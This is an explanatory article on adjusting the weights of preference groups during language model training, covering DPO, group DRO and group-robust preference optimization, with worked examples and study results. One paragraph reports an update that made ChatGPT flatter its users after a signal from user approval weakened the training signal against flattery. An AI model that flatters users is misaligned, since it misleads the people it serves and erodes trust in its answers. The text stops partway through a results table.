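# Adaptive weighting of preference groups during model training

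## How group preferences enter training, and where the weights act

Developers usually train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages. First, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Then, in preference training, people compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they chose. This second stage is simplest when people agree, but they often disagree about religion, politics, or how blunt an answer should be.

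A preference group is a set of people, such as a country or a demographic group, whose judgments the developer treats as one source in training. A group weight is the number that scales that group's influence on the training update. Every training run has group weights, even if nobody chose them, because a group that supplies more comparisons has more influence on the model. Adaptive weighting changes the weights during training based on a measured signal, such as how badly the model currently predicts each group's choices.

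### From comparisons to a trained model

The raw material is a pairwise comparison. A person sees a prompt $x$ and two answers, and picks one. To turn picks into something a computer can optimize, developers need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of a pick depend on the gap between two rewards:

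$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. At a gap of 0, people pick each answer half the time. They pick the better answer 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 95% of the time at a gap of 3.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard way to use this. A second network, the reward model, learns to assign scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. In practice it minimizes the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. Reinforcement learning follows: the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model in this role a policy,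 written $\pi$, and the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable on answers like those it learned from, and because without it the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

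Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Rafailov and colleagues turned this relation round, so that the reward becomes $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between new and old probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt that extra term cancels, which leaves a loss on the policy itself:

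$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)\big],\qquad s(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The score $s(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer $y$ more likely, and negative if it has made $y$ less likely.

None of these formulas contains a term for who made the comparison.

### Eighty people against twenty

Suppose 100 people each compare answers A and B to the same prompt. Eighty form one group and all prefer A; the other twenty all prefer B. With one vote per person, the reward gap that best fits the data is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, because $\sigma$ equals 0.8 there. The reward model therefore matches the split, but the trained policy amplifies it when $\beta$ is below 1. If the policy started out even between A and B, the exact solution above gives final odds of $4^{1/\beta}$ to 1 in favor of A. At $\beta=1$ the odds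 are 4 to 1, which matches the population. At $\beta=0.1$ they are about a million to one, so the policy almost never gives the answer the twenty prefer.

If each group instead gets half of the total weight, each of the twenty counts four times as much as each of the eighty. The weighted vote is then a tie and the reward gap is zero, so the model chooses between A and B as it did before preference training.

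| Weight on the group of 20 | Weighted support for A | Reward gap, A minus B | Odds of A to B at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (one vote per person) | 80% | 1.39 | about 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 0.45 | 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 0.50 (equal weight per group) | 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.55 | 45% | −0.20 | 1 to 7.4 |
| 0.60 | 40% | −0.41 | 1 to 58 |

Near the middle of the table, a small change in the weight reverses the outcome, which matters a lot when a rule adjusts the weights during training.

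Real groups disagree internally, unlike those in the example, but the averaging is general. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, showed that a single reward model fitted to pooled comparisons recovers a weighted average of the groups' preferences, with each group weighted by its share of the feedback. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) By default, each comparison therefore counts equally, so a person who labels ten pairs has ten times the weight of a person who labels one.

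### Loss, reward, or the comparisons themselves

A developer who wants different weights can apply them to the loss, to the reward, or to the choice of which comparisons to collect.

When the weights act on the loss, the trainer minimizes $\sum_g \alpha_g L_g$, where $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$'s comparisons and $\alpha_g$ is the group's weight. Doubling $\alpha_g$ doubles the contribution of each of the group's comparisons to the gradient. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies weights this way to the DPO loss and a closely related loss. The approach needs a group label on every comparison but no reward model.

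Weights on the reward apply later, when the model is already writing answers. Each group has its own scoring function, and the trainer combines the scores into one number before the reinforcement-learning update. In *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), each group scores the model's new answers on its own machine and sends back only the scores, so its preference data never leave that machine. The central server can then take a plain average, the minimum (the idea behind MaxMin-RLHF, where only the worst-served group counts at each step), or an average whose weights change. Differences in scale matter here, though they are rarely a problem when weighting the loss. If one group's scores run from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 1, "equal" weights give the first group ten times the influence, so it matters that *APPA* puts all scores in the range from 0 to 1.

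Both methods work with whatever answers are available, and that can be the larger problem. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and put the same prompts to 21 language models. They placed people and models on two axes from cross-national values research, one running from secular to traditional values and the other from self-expression to survival, meaning economic and physical security. People were spread widely along these axes in every country, but the models' English answers clustered in the secular, self-expressive corner and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

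Comparisons can reveal only preferences on which the candidate replies differ. When a user writes about struggling with a loss, some people would prefer a reply that draws on faith and others a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the first group cannot register its preference, and no weight applied afterwards can restore it. In sets of four answers sampled the usual way, a traditional answer appeared on average 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30%. When Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four responses representing diverse values, those figures rose to 60% and 53%. Models trained on these responses with standard methods learned the missing preferences much better than models trained on answers sampled from all 21 models.

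### Fixed and adaptive weights

A fixed weight stays the same throughout training, but the choice of fixed weights still matters. The training data of Ramesh and colleagues include 712 items from Japan and 309 from China. Weighting every item equally gives Japan 2.3 times China's influence. Dividing each item's weight by the number of items from its country, a form of importance sampling, gives the two countries equal influence. Weighting by population would give China more than ten times Japan's influence. Pollsters face the same choice. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) note in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that survey answers can be averaged with every respondent counted equally or with weights that correct for people the sample under-represents.

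Inverse-size weights correct only for differences in how much data each group supplies. If two groups supply the same number of comparisons, training proceeds as if there were no weights, even when one group's preferences are much harder for the model to learn. An adaptive rule can respond to that difference because it bases the weights on the model's results for each group.

Such a rule has four parts. The signal is the quantity used to adjust the weights: a group's loss, its reward history, its excess loss (its loss minus a reference model's loss on the same group), or the accuracy of its past feedback. Most of the ethical judgment lies in choosing this signal. Weighting by need favors the groups the model currently serves worst, while weighting by accuracy favors people whose past feedback proved correct, so the same group could gain under one and lose under the other. The update turns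 the signal into new weights. A common form, multiplicative weights, multiplies each weight by an exponential of its signal and rescales the weights to sum to one.

The speed at which weights change and the limits on them probably deserve more attention than they get. In APPA, each group's running score keeps 80% of its old value at every step and takes 20% from the newest batch, so it needs about three steps to absorb half of a lasting change. A faster rule would react to noise, and a slower one would keep favoring a group after its need had passed. Limits keep the weights from becoming extreme. APPA's formula leaves every group some weight, and a separate threshold returns the system to a plain average once the groups' rewards are nearly equal. Because the values in the table above change steeply around 0.5, a rule without gradual updates and limits could plausibly flip a model's answer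 back and forth.

### One answer for everyone, or one for each group

The example of the eighty and the twenty assumed a shared policy, a model that gives every group the same answer. Ramesh and colleagues instead train a group-conditioned policy by adding the group's name or number to the prompt. With enough data and capacity, such a model can give A to the eighty and B to the twenty whatever the groups' weights, as long as both are above zero.

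Under a shared policy, the weights therefore determine whose preference prevails, whereas under a group-conditioned policy they mainly determine whose errors the trainer corrects first and who benefits from limited capacity.

Putting the group's name in the prompt also changes what a high loss means. Suppose a shared reward model, which isn't told the group, predicts that a person will choose A with probability 0.8. The loss is then 0.22 for the group that prefers A and 1.61 for the group that prefers B. The higher of the two losses is smallest at a prediction of 0.5, where both are 0.69. Further training can't lower it, because the remaining loss comes entirely from disagreement between the groups. When the prompt names the group, both losses can fall towards zero, so a high loss suggests that the model still has something to learn or that members of the group disagree. A good result for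 adaptive weights in a group-conditioned test is therefore evidence about learning speed and balance, but much weaker evidence that the same rule would strike a fair compromise in a model that must give everyone one answer.

Conditioning on the group can avoid the conflict, but the system must then know which group a user belongs to, and a group label can produce a caricature. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked a model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. The model assigned a 73.9% probability to "morally unacceptable", an option that about 31% of Russians surveyed had chosen. The study changed only the prompt, and training on each group's data might do better, but a single answer for "Russia" would still override the Russians who disagree with it.

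### Two surveys that stand in for preference groups

That finding comes from work with GlobalOpinionQA, one of two survey datasets that several adaptive schemes rely on. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built it from 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, it gives the share of respondents in each country who chose each option, so countries serve as the preference groups. The other dataset, OpinionQA, covers only the United States. Santurkar and colleagues built it from 1,498 questions in Pew's American Trends Panel, with answers broken down by 60 demographic groups. They found that the models of the time poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons.

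These datasets are convenient because they have real group labels, which ordinary preference data often lack. Researchers have to adapt them, though, because a survey answer is not a comparison between two chatbot replies. Ramesh and colleagues treat a country's most popular option as the winner and a randomly drawn alternative as the loser, so a country that splits 51 to 49 on a yes-or-no question yields the same training pair as one that splits 95 to 5. Srewa and colleagues keep the proportions and reward the model for reproducing them, though their targets come from a separate model that predicts each group's answers. Both experiments test small language models, with between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters, on opinion polls. Whether such results carry over to large models in open conversation is mostly untested. Santurkar and colleagues also warned against indiscriminately optimizing for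 OpinionQA, because an exact match with public opinion may not be desirable.

### What leading developers disclose

OpenAI's public documents from 2025 and early 2026 that deal most directly with weighing feedback describe no group weights. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, comes closest. It explains that OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval, and that their "relative weighting" shapes the model's behavior. These signals do not correspond to groups of people. In that update, OpenAI added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

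Two other OpenAI projects used preferences collected directly from the public. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, ranked model answers. OpenAI used the results to revise its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The project focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement to future research. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) then released criteria for good answers that the same study had collected. Their scoring formula weights each criterion by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by sixteen people therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single rater, whatever group the raters belong to. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed version of the dataset often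 reflects the dominant perspectives among participants, and they present the scores mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research.

Zhang and colleagues at Meta balanced the 233,319 comparisons in their open research dataset by age, gender and ethnicity within each of the five countries, a choice fixed at collection. At Anthropic, Durmus and colleagues reported in 2023 that the human feedback behind the model they studied came mainly from North Americans, which by default weighted groups very unevenly. The company now also relies on a written statement of intended values, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes its own role in training as crucial. To the extent that such a text replaces feedback, the people who write it determine whose preferences count.

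It is not known whether Google, xAI and the Chinese developers weight feedback by group. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on how much they disclose and found that the average had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. A company's silence is therefore little evidence that it doesn't weight feedback by group, and any developer could be doing so today without outsiders being able to tell.

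## Group DRO: more weight for the group with the highest loss

Most adaptive rules proposed for preference groups are based on group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Its standard form comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which addresses the problem that a classifier can do well on average while failing badly on a small group. The paper is about classifying images and text, so its groups are kinds of examples rather than sets of people.

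One of the test datasets, Waterbirds, was built to produce this failure. The researchers pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that, in the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A network can therefore get most answers right from the background alone. Only 56 training images show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss over all examples, the network classified 97.3% of test images correctly but only 60.0% of those in its worst group.

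Like a shared policy, the classifier receives no group label when it makes a prediction. But every photograph has a correct answer, so a good enough classifier could serve all the groups at once. No single policy can fully satisfy groups of people whose preferences conflict, so some of the evidence below may not apply to them.

### The objective and the update

Group DRO minimizes the worst-group loss, meaning the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

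$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{g}\,L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\alpha}\,\sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and the group weights $\alpha_g$ are never negative and sum to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and equals it when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The right-hand side describes a game in which one player adjusts the weights to raise the weighted loss and the other adjusts the model to lower it.

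In each training step the trainer makes one move for each player. The first updates the group weights by multiplicative weights:

$$\alpha_g \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\alpha_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h \alpha_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

The second is an ordinary gradient step on the model, with each group's gradient scaled by its new weight. In practice, the trainer estimates $L_g$ from a small batch of examples. The step size $\eta$ sets how strongly the weights respond to these losses.

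Suppose three groups start with equal weights and $\eta=1$, a value large enough to make the changes easy to see. The losses are invented, but plausible in that the model improves on group C as C gains weight, and gets slightly worse on A.

| Step | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C | New weight of A | New weight of B | New weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
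| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.219 | 0.295 | 0.486 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.168 | 0.276 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.281 | 0.565 |

At step 3, B and C have the same loss, but C has twice B's weight because the exponential factors from each step accumulate. A group's weight is proportional to $e^{\eta S_g}$, where $S_g$ is the sum of its losses so far, which is 2.2 for C and 1.5 for B. C's weight starts to fall relative to B's only once C's loss has dropped below B's, which is one reason the weights can cycle.

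### Why gradual updates replaced picking the worst group

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) used a blunter rule slightly earlier. It trained a language model on a mixture of restaurant reviews and news, using topics found by clustering as the groups, and capped each topic's weight at a fixed multiple of its share of the text. At every step, the method ranked the topics by their average past loss and, starting with the highest, gave each as much weight as the cap allowed until no weight remained. With a cap of five times its share, a topic that makes up 10% of the text and has the highest loss gets half of the weight. If the next topic makes up 20% of the text, it gets the other half, and the remaining 70% of the text has no influence on that step.

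When reviews made up only a tenth of the training text, the rule lowered the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. But tiny changes in two topics' losses can swap their ranking and send a weight from its maximum to zero. In the three-group example, a trainer that always picked the group with the highest loss would find B and C tied at step 3 and could jump between them from then on. Oren and colleagues reported that training could become unstable when the cap was loose. They never let the cap exceed five times a topic's natural weight, gave every topic at least a tenth of its natural weight, and ranked topics by a running average that favors recent losses.

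Sagawa and colleagues also saw instability with this algorithm, and they credit the gradual update with removing it. Under multiplicative weights, a small change in the losses produces only a small change in the weights. The gradual update also let them prove that the method converges when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no local minimum worse than the global one. The gap between the method's worst-group loss and the best achievable one then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the support for gradual updates there is empirical, and they worked well in these experiments.

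### Why the method needs strong regularization

The main experiments used Waterbirds and two larger datasets. In CelebA, a network decides whether a celebrity's hair is blond or dark, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" usually appear in contradictory pairs, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs contain such a word and have a second sentence that follows from the first. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test examples, in percent.

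| Setting | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, long training | Ordinary | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | Ordinary | 21.3 | 37.8 | not reported |
| | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | not reported |
| Early stopping | Ordinary | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO barely helped on two of the three datasets. The networks had fitted nearly every training example, including those in the smallest groups, so every $L_g$ was close to zero, every factor $e^{\eta L_g}$ was close to 1, and the weights stopped changing. The networks still failed on new examples from the small groups, but these failures did not affect the training loss.

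Group DRO therefore needs strong regularization, which here means anything that keeps the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues either added a penalty on large parameters, at 10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds, or stopped training early, after one pass over the images instead of 50 or 300. A network that can't fit every example will be less accurate on some groups, and the weights determine which ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the network classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples correctly after ordinary training, compared with 97.5% after group DRO. Group DRO with early stopping lowered average accuracy by one to three points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still gives strong regularization or early stopping as the way to make the method work,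 and notes that the method needs group labels for all training and validation examples.

The group labels don't have to be perfect. In one test on CelebA, the researchers replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, but that was still far above the 37.8% from ordinary training. This is mildly encouraging for preference groups, because a country or an age band is at best a rough proxy for what people want.

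Giving each group the same fixed total weight is much simpler than adapting the weights, and it produced most of the gain on images. With every method tuned, fixed weights reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO and 63.7% and 47.8% for ordinary training. On MultiNLI, however, fixed weights reached 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training at 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. The fixed weights apparently gave the rarest group too much weight at the expense of the others. A group's size was a poor guide to how much weight it needed, which is probably the paper's best evidence for adaptive weighting.

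Changing the weights also has a theoretical advantage. With convex losses, some fixed weights always lead to the same solution as group DRO, but finding them requires solving the worst-group problem first. With non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a two-example case where the lowest achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimizing the weighted loss under any fixed weights gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

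### Long training and brief fine-tuning

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the unregularized method fails for overparameterized models, which have more parameters than training examples. If such a model trains long enough, it ends up nearly the same as it would have with ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). The theorem applies to generalized reweighting, which includes every method that minimizes a weighted sum of the training losses at each step, whether the weights are fixed or adaptive.

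The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only the proportions. The parameters therefore stay within a space that has one dimension per training example, and exactly one point in that space fits all the examples. If the training loss goes to zero, the parameters must converge to that point regardless of the weights. Zhai and colleagues checked this by training a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

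They extended the proof to very wide neural networks. Even with a mild penalty on the parameters, if the training loss falls below some small $\varepsilon$, the predictions differ from those of ordinary training only by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. They proved a similar result for linear models with the logistic loss, which is the form DPO uses, as long as no example's weight shrinks to zero.

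The theorem's relevance to preference training depends on two conditions. One is long training, but developers usually fine-tune a language model for only a few passes over the data. Of the early experiments, the one on MultiNLI is closest to that practice because it started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. Group DRO led ordinary training on the worst group by 11.7 points after three passes, but by only 0.7 after 20. The theorem therefore describes long training well but doesn't rule out a large benefit from stopping early. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some tasks, but they point to broader benchmarks on which it made little difference. In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) likewise found that group DRO did worse than ordinary training on four of five evaluations from WILDS, a collection of real-world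 datasets. On the fifth, detecting toxic comments, it led by 14 points.

The theorem's other condition is that the model can fit all its training data. A shared policy can't do this when its groups disagree, so the weights keep affecting the result however long it trains. The theorem is a more serious concern for a group-conditioned policy, which can fit each group's preferences separately.

Evidence from current language models is limited and mixed. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to label messages between patients and clinicians. The groups were nine categories of message, such as shared decision-making. Standard group DRO helped the largest model but lowered the scores of the three smaller ones by an average of 1.9 points on the main labels and 1.6 on the finer ones.

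Fodeh and colleagues say part of the problem is that a batch may contain only one or two examples from a rare group, or none, so the measured losses fluctuate and the weights do too. Their version averages each group's loss over time. It gives extra weight, up to a limit, only to groups that stay difficult, and never reduces the other groups' influence below normal. This beat ordinary fine-tuning at all four sizes, though only by about one point on average.

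### When a noisy group takes all the weight

A group's loss can be high because the model has neglected the group, or because nobody could predict its labels. Group DRO gives the group more weight in either case. Piratla and colleagues showed the consequence with a simple linear classifier and three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. The correct rule was the same for all three groups, but the researchers flipped 20% of the first group's training labels at random. Group DRO trained only on this noisy group, even though the group of 100 was the natural candidate for extra weight.

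Gradual updates don't prevent this. A classifier that has learned the true rule and gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.22 on a clean group and 0.50 on a group with 20% of its labels flipped. No classifier can do better on the noisy group without memorizing the errors. The gap of 0.28 never closes, so its effect on the weights compounds. With $\eta=0.01$ and equal weights at the start, the noisy group has 16 times the weight of a clean group after 1,000 steps and 256 times after 2,000. With a smaller $\eta$, this ratio grows more slowly but still keeps growing.

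Preference data can produce the same gap without any errors. If a group's members split 80 to 20 on every question, the model's loss on that group can't fall below 0.50 either. An excess-loss signal is meant to distinguish such a group from a neglected one.

Label noise sharply lowers group DRO's worst-group accuracy on realistic data. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped labels at random in every group. With 10% flipped, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9% on Waterbirds and from 89.3% to 66.9% on CelebA. With 30% flipped, it fell to 52.2% on Waterbirds and 54.8% on CelebA. Related worst-case methods have the same weakness. In *DORO* (2021), flipping 20% of the labels in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, barely affected ordinary training but badly hurt two methods that put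 extra weight on high-loss examples.

### Remedies and their assumptions about disagreement

Piratla and colleagues kept multiplicative weights but changed the signal. Their method, common gradient descent, favors the group whose training step would do most to lower the loss of all the groups together. It estimates this from the groups' gradients $v_g$, the directions in which each group would move the model's parameters:

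$$\text{signal}_g=\sum_h \sqrt{L_g L_h}\,\cos(v_g, v_h)$$

The cosine is 1 when two groups' gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If all the groups' gradients are perpendicular to each other, only the group's own term $L_g$ remains, and the rule reduces to group DRO. In the test with flipped labels, the new rule avoided concentrating on the noisy group. Its worst-group test loss was 0.25, compared with 0.35 for group DRO, and the variance of its learned parameters across six runs was 0.32, compared with 1.88. In a similar test on images of digits, worst-group accuracy was 88.8% for the new rule and 85.9% for group DRO.

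This works because all three groups followed the same underlying rule, so what helped one tended to help the others. Preference groups, however, may want opposite things. Suppose two groups agree completely and have equal losses, while a third wants the opposite. Under the formula above, the third group gains weight relative to the other two only if its loss is more than four times theirs. This protects a classifier against bad labels, but in a shared policy it could deny a minority influence because it disagrees.

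Another approach is to limit how far the weights can move. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) include an optional penalty of strength $\nu$ on unequal weights. If the penalty is the KL divergence, a common choice, the best weights for a given set of losses are proportional to $e^{L_g/\nu}$. At $\nu=0.2$, the loss gap of 0.28 from the flipped labels then gives the noisy group four times the weight of a clean one, and the ratio grows no further. The penalty would also limit the weight of a group that the model really had neglected. Cao and colleagues proved that their algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best achievable worst-group loss, even when labels are wrong in arbitrary ways. The proof covers only a single artificial neuron, but they also report promising results for a weight update based on the algorithm on benchmarks for pretraining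 language models.

The best results under label noise come from methods that don't use training loss to set the weights. Jo and colleagues start from a small validation set with trusted labels and known groups, and choose the mix of groups they want the model to serve. They then compare each training example with the trusted examples that have the same label, and give it more weight the better it matches that mix. A landbird mislabeled as a waterbird looks unlike the trusted waterbirds, so it gets little weight. With 30% of labels flipped, this method kept worst-group accuracy at 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA. With 60% of labels flipped in the minority groups alone, it still reached 78.3% and 84.8%. The weights are fixed before training begins, so this is not adaptive weighting. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies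 on a trusted set, and estimates how much each training example helps or hurts performance on it. Nearly all mislabeled examples from minority groups get weights close to zero, and worst-group accuracy drops only slightly with up to 40% of labels corrupted.

An expert can label a trusted set of bird photographs. No expert can do this for preferences, so the nearest equivalent is probably a carefully run survey of each group. The survey could expose careless labeling, but someone would still have to decide how to treat a group whose members honestly disagree.

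## Group Robust Preference Optimization: preferences from five countries

Group Robust Preference Optimization, which Ramesh and colleagues published in 2024, applies group DRO to human preferences. It adjusts each group's weight according to the group's loss on its own comparisons. The paper abbreviates the name to GRPO, which usually stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm. The method has two versions, GR-DPO, which uses the DPO loss, and GR-IPO, which uses a squared loss.

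### The worst-group objective

If $x$ is a question, $x_g$ is the same question with the name or number of group $g$ added. The group's loss is the average DPO loss over its comparisons $D_g$:

$$L_g(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_g,y_w,y_l)\sim D_g}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)\big],\qquad s(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_g)}$$

GR-DPO looks for the policy with the lowest worst-group loss:

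$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{g}\,L_g(\pi)\;=\;\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\alpha}\,\sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi)$$

This is the game from group DRO, with a language model in place of the classifier.

DPO combines two steps: learning a reward from comparisons and finding the best policy for that reward. A worst-group criterion could apply to either. Ramesh and colleagues proved that applying it only to the policy step has no effect. Because the prompt names the group, the best policy for Japan's prompts doesn't depend on Nigeria's preferences, so this step involves no trade-off between groups. The criterion matters only when the model learns from the comparisons, because the groups then compete for limited parameters and training steps.

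GR-IPO addresses a weakness of DPO. Most comparisons appear in the data only once, with one winner, so the model can keep lowering the DPO loss by making the loser ever less likely, whatever the value of $\beta$. Identity preference optimization (IPO) aims for a fixed gap instead:

$$\ell_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\frac{s(y_w)-s(y_l)}{\beta}$$

The country experiment uses $\beta=0.01$, so the target for $h$ is 50. A model that still matches $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has $h=0$ and a loss of $50^2=2{,}500$, which is why the losses in that experiment look so large.

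### One training step

GR-DPO starts with a weight for each group and repeats four operations:

1. Draw one comparison at random from the pooled data. It comes from group $g$ with probability $N_g/N$, where $N_g$ is the number of comparisons from that group and $N$ is the total.
2. Compute the loss on that comparison, $\ell=-\log\sigma(s(y_w)-s(y_l))$, and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta N\ell/N_g}$.
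3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the model, with the gradient of $\ell$ multiplied by $N\alpha_g/N_g$, where $\alpha_g$ is the new weight.

The paper's algorithm section omits the minus sign in $\ell$, which would reverse both updates. The objective and the slides that Ramesh and colleagues presented with the paper include the sign.

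The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for group size. The five countries supplied 2,539 items, of which 28% came from Japan and 12% from China. With $\eta=0.01$ and a loss of 0.7, one draw from Japan multiplies Japan's weight by 1.025, and one draw from China multiplies China's by 1.059. Items from China are drawn less often but raise its weight more each time, so two countries with the same average loss gain weight at the same average rate. The drawback is that a small group's weight moves in larger, rarer jumps, each of which depends on a single answer.

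Drawing the groups with equal probability would make the correction unnecessary. Ramesh and colleagues analyzed that option and derived a better error bound for it. The bound for the pooled draw contains $N/N_g$ for the smallest group, which is 8.2 for China, while the bound for equal draws contains the number of groups, which is 5. Equal draws would therefore need about 40% fewer steps for the same guarantee. They still chose the pooled draw because they found it more numerically stable.

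The gradient in the fourth operation already weights each comparison in proportion to $\sigma(s(y_l)-s(y_w))$, which is 0.88 if the model scores the loser 2 higher than the winner and 0.12 if it scores the loser 2 lower. Ordinary DPO thus gives more weight to comparisons that the model gets wrong, and the group weight further increases the weight of groups that have had many such comparisons in the past.

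### What the convergence proof covers

Ramesh and colleagues proved that after $T$ steps the worst-group loss exceeds the best achievable value by at most an amount of order $T^{-1/2}$, the same rate as for group DRO. The proof needs a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, bounded, and limited in how fast it can change. The DPO loss meets these conditions if the developer trains only the last layer of the language model and the reference policy gives every answer the same probability. In that case there is also an equilibrium, which is a policy and a set of weights such that neither player can gain by changing its own choice.

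The guarantee is for the average of the parameters over all steps, but the published algorithm returns the parameters from the last step, which can be much worse if the group weights oscillate. The proof also doesn't apply to the country experiment, because that experiment adapted every layer of the model.

### Two simulated groups

The simulations used two groups, eight possible answers, 300 comparisons and a known reward formula for each group. Ramesh and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs. They varied the group sizes, with a split of 20 to 80, and the difficulty of the comparisons. The two answers in a comparison were as far apart as possible in the easy group and adjacent in the hard group, which made their rewards harder to tell apart. The baselines were ordinary training and importance sampling.

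| What differs between the groups | Importance sampling | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | Removes most of the disadvantage | Slightly better, or the same |
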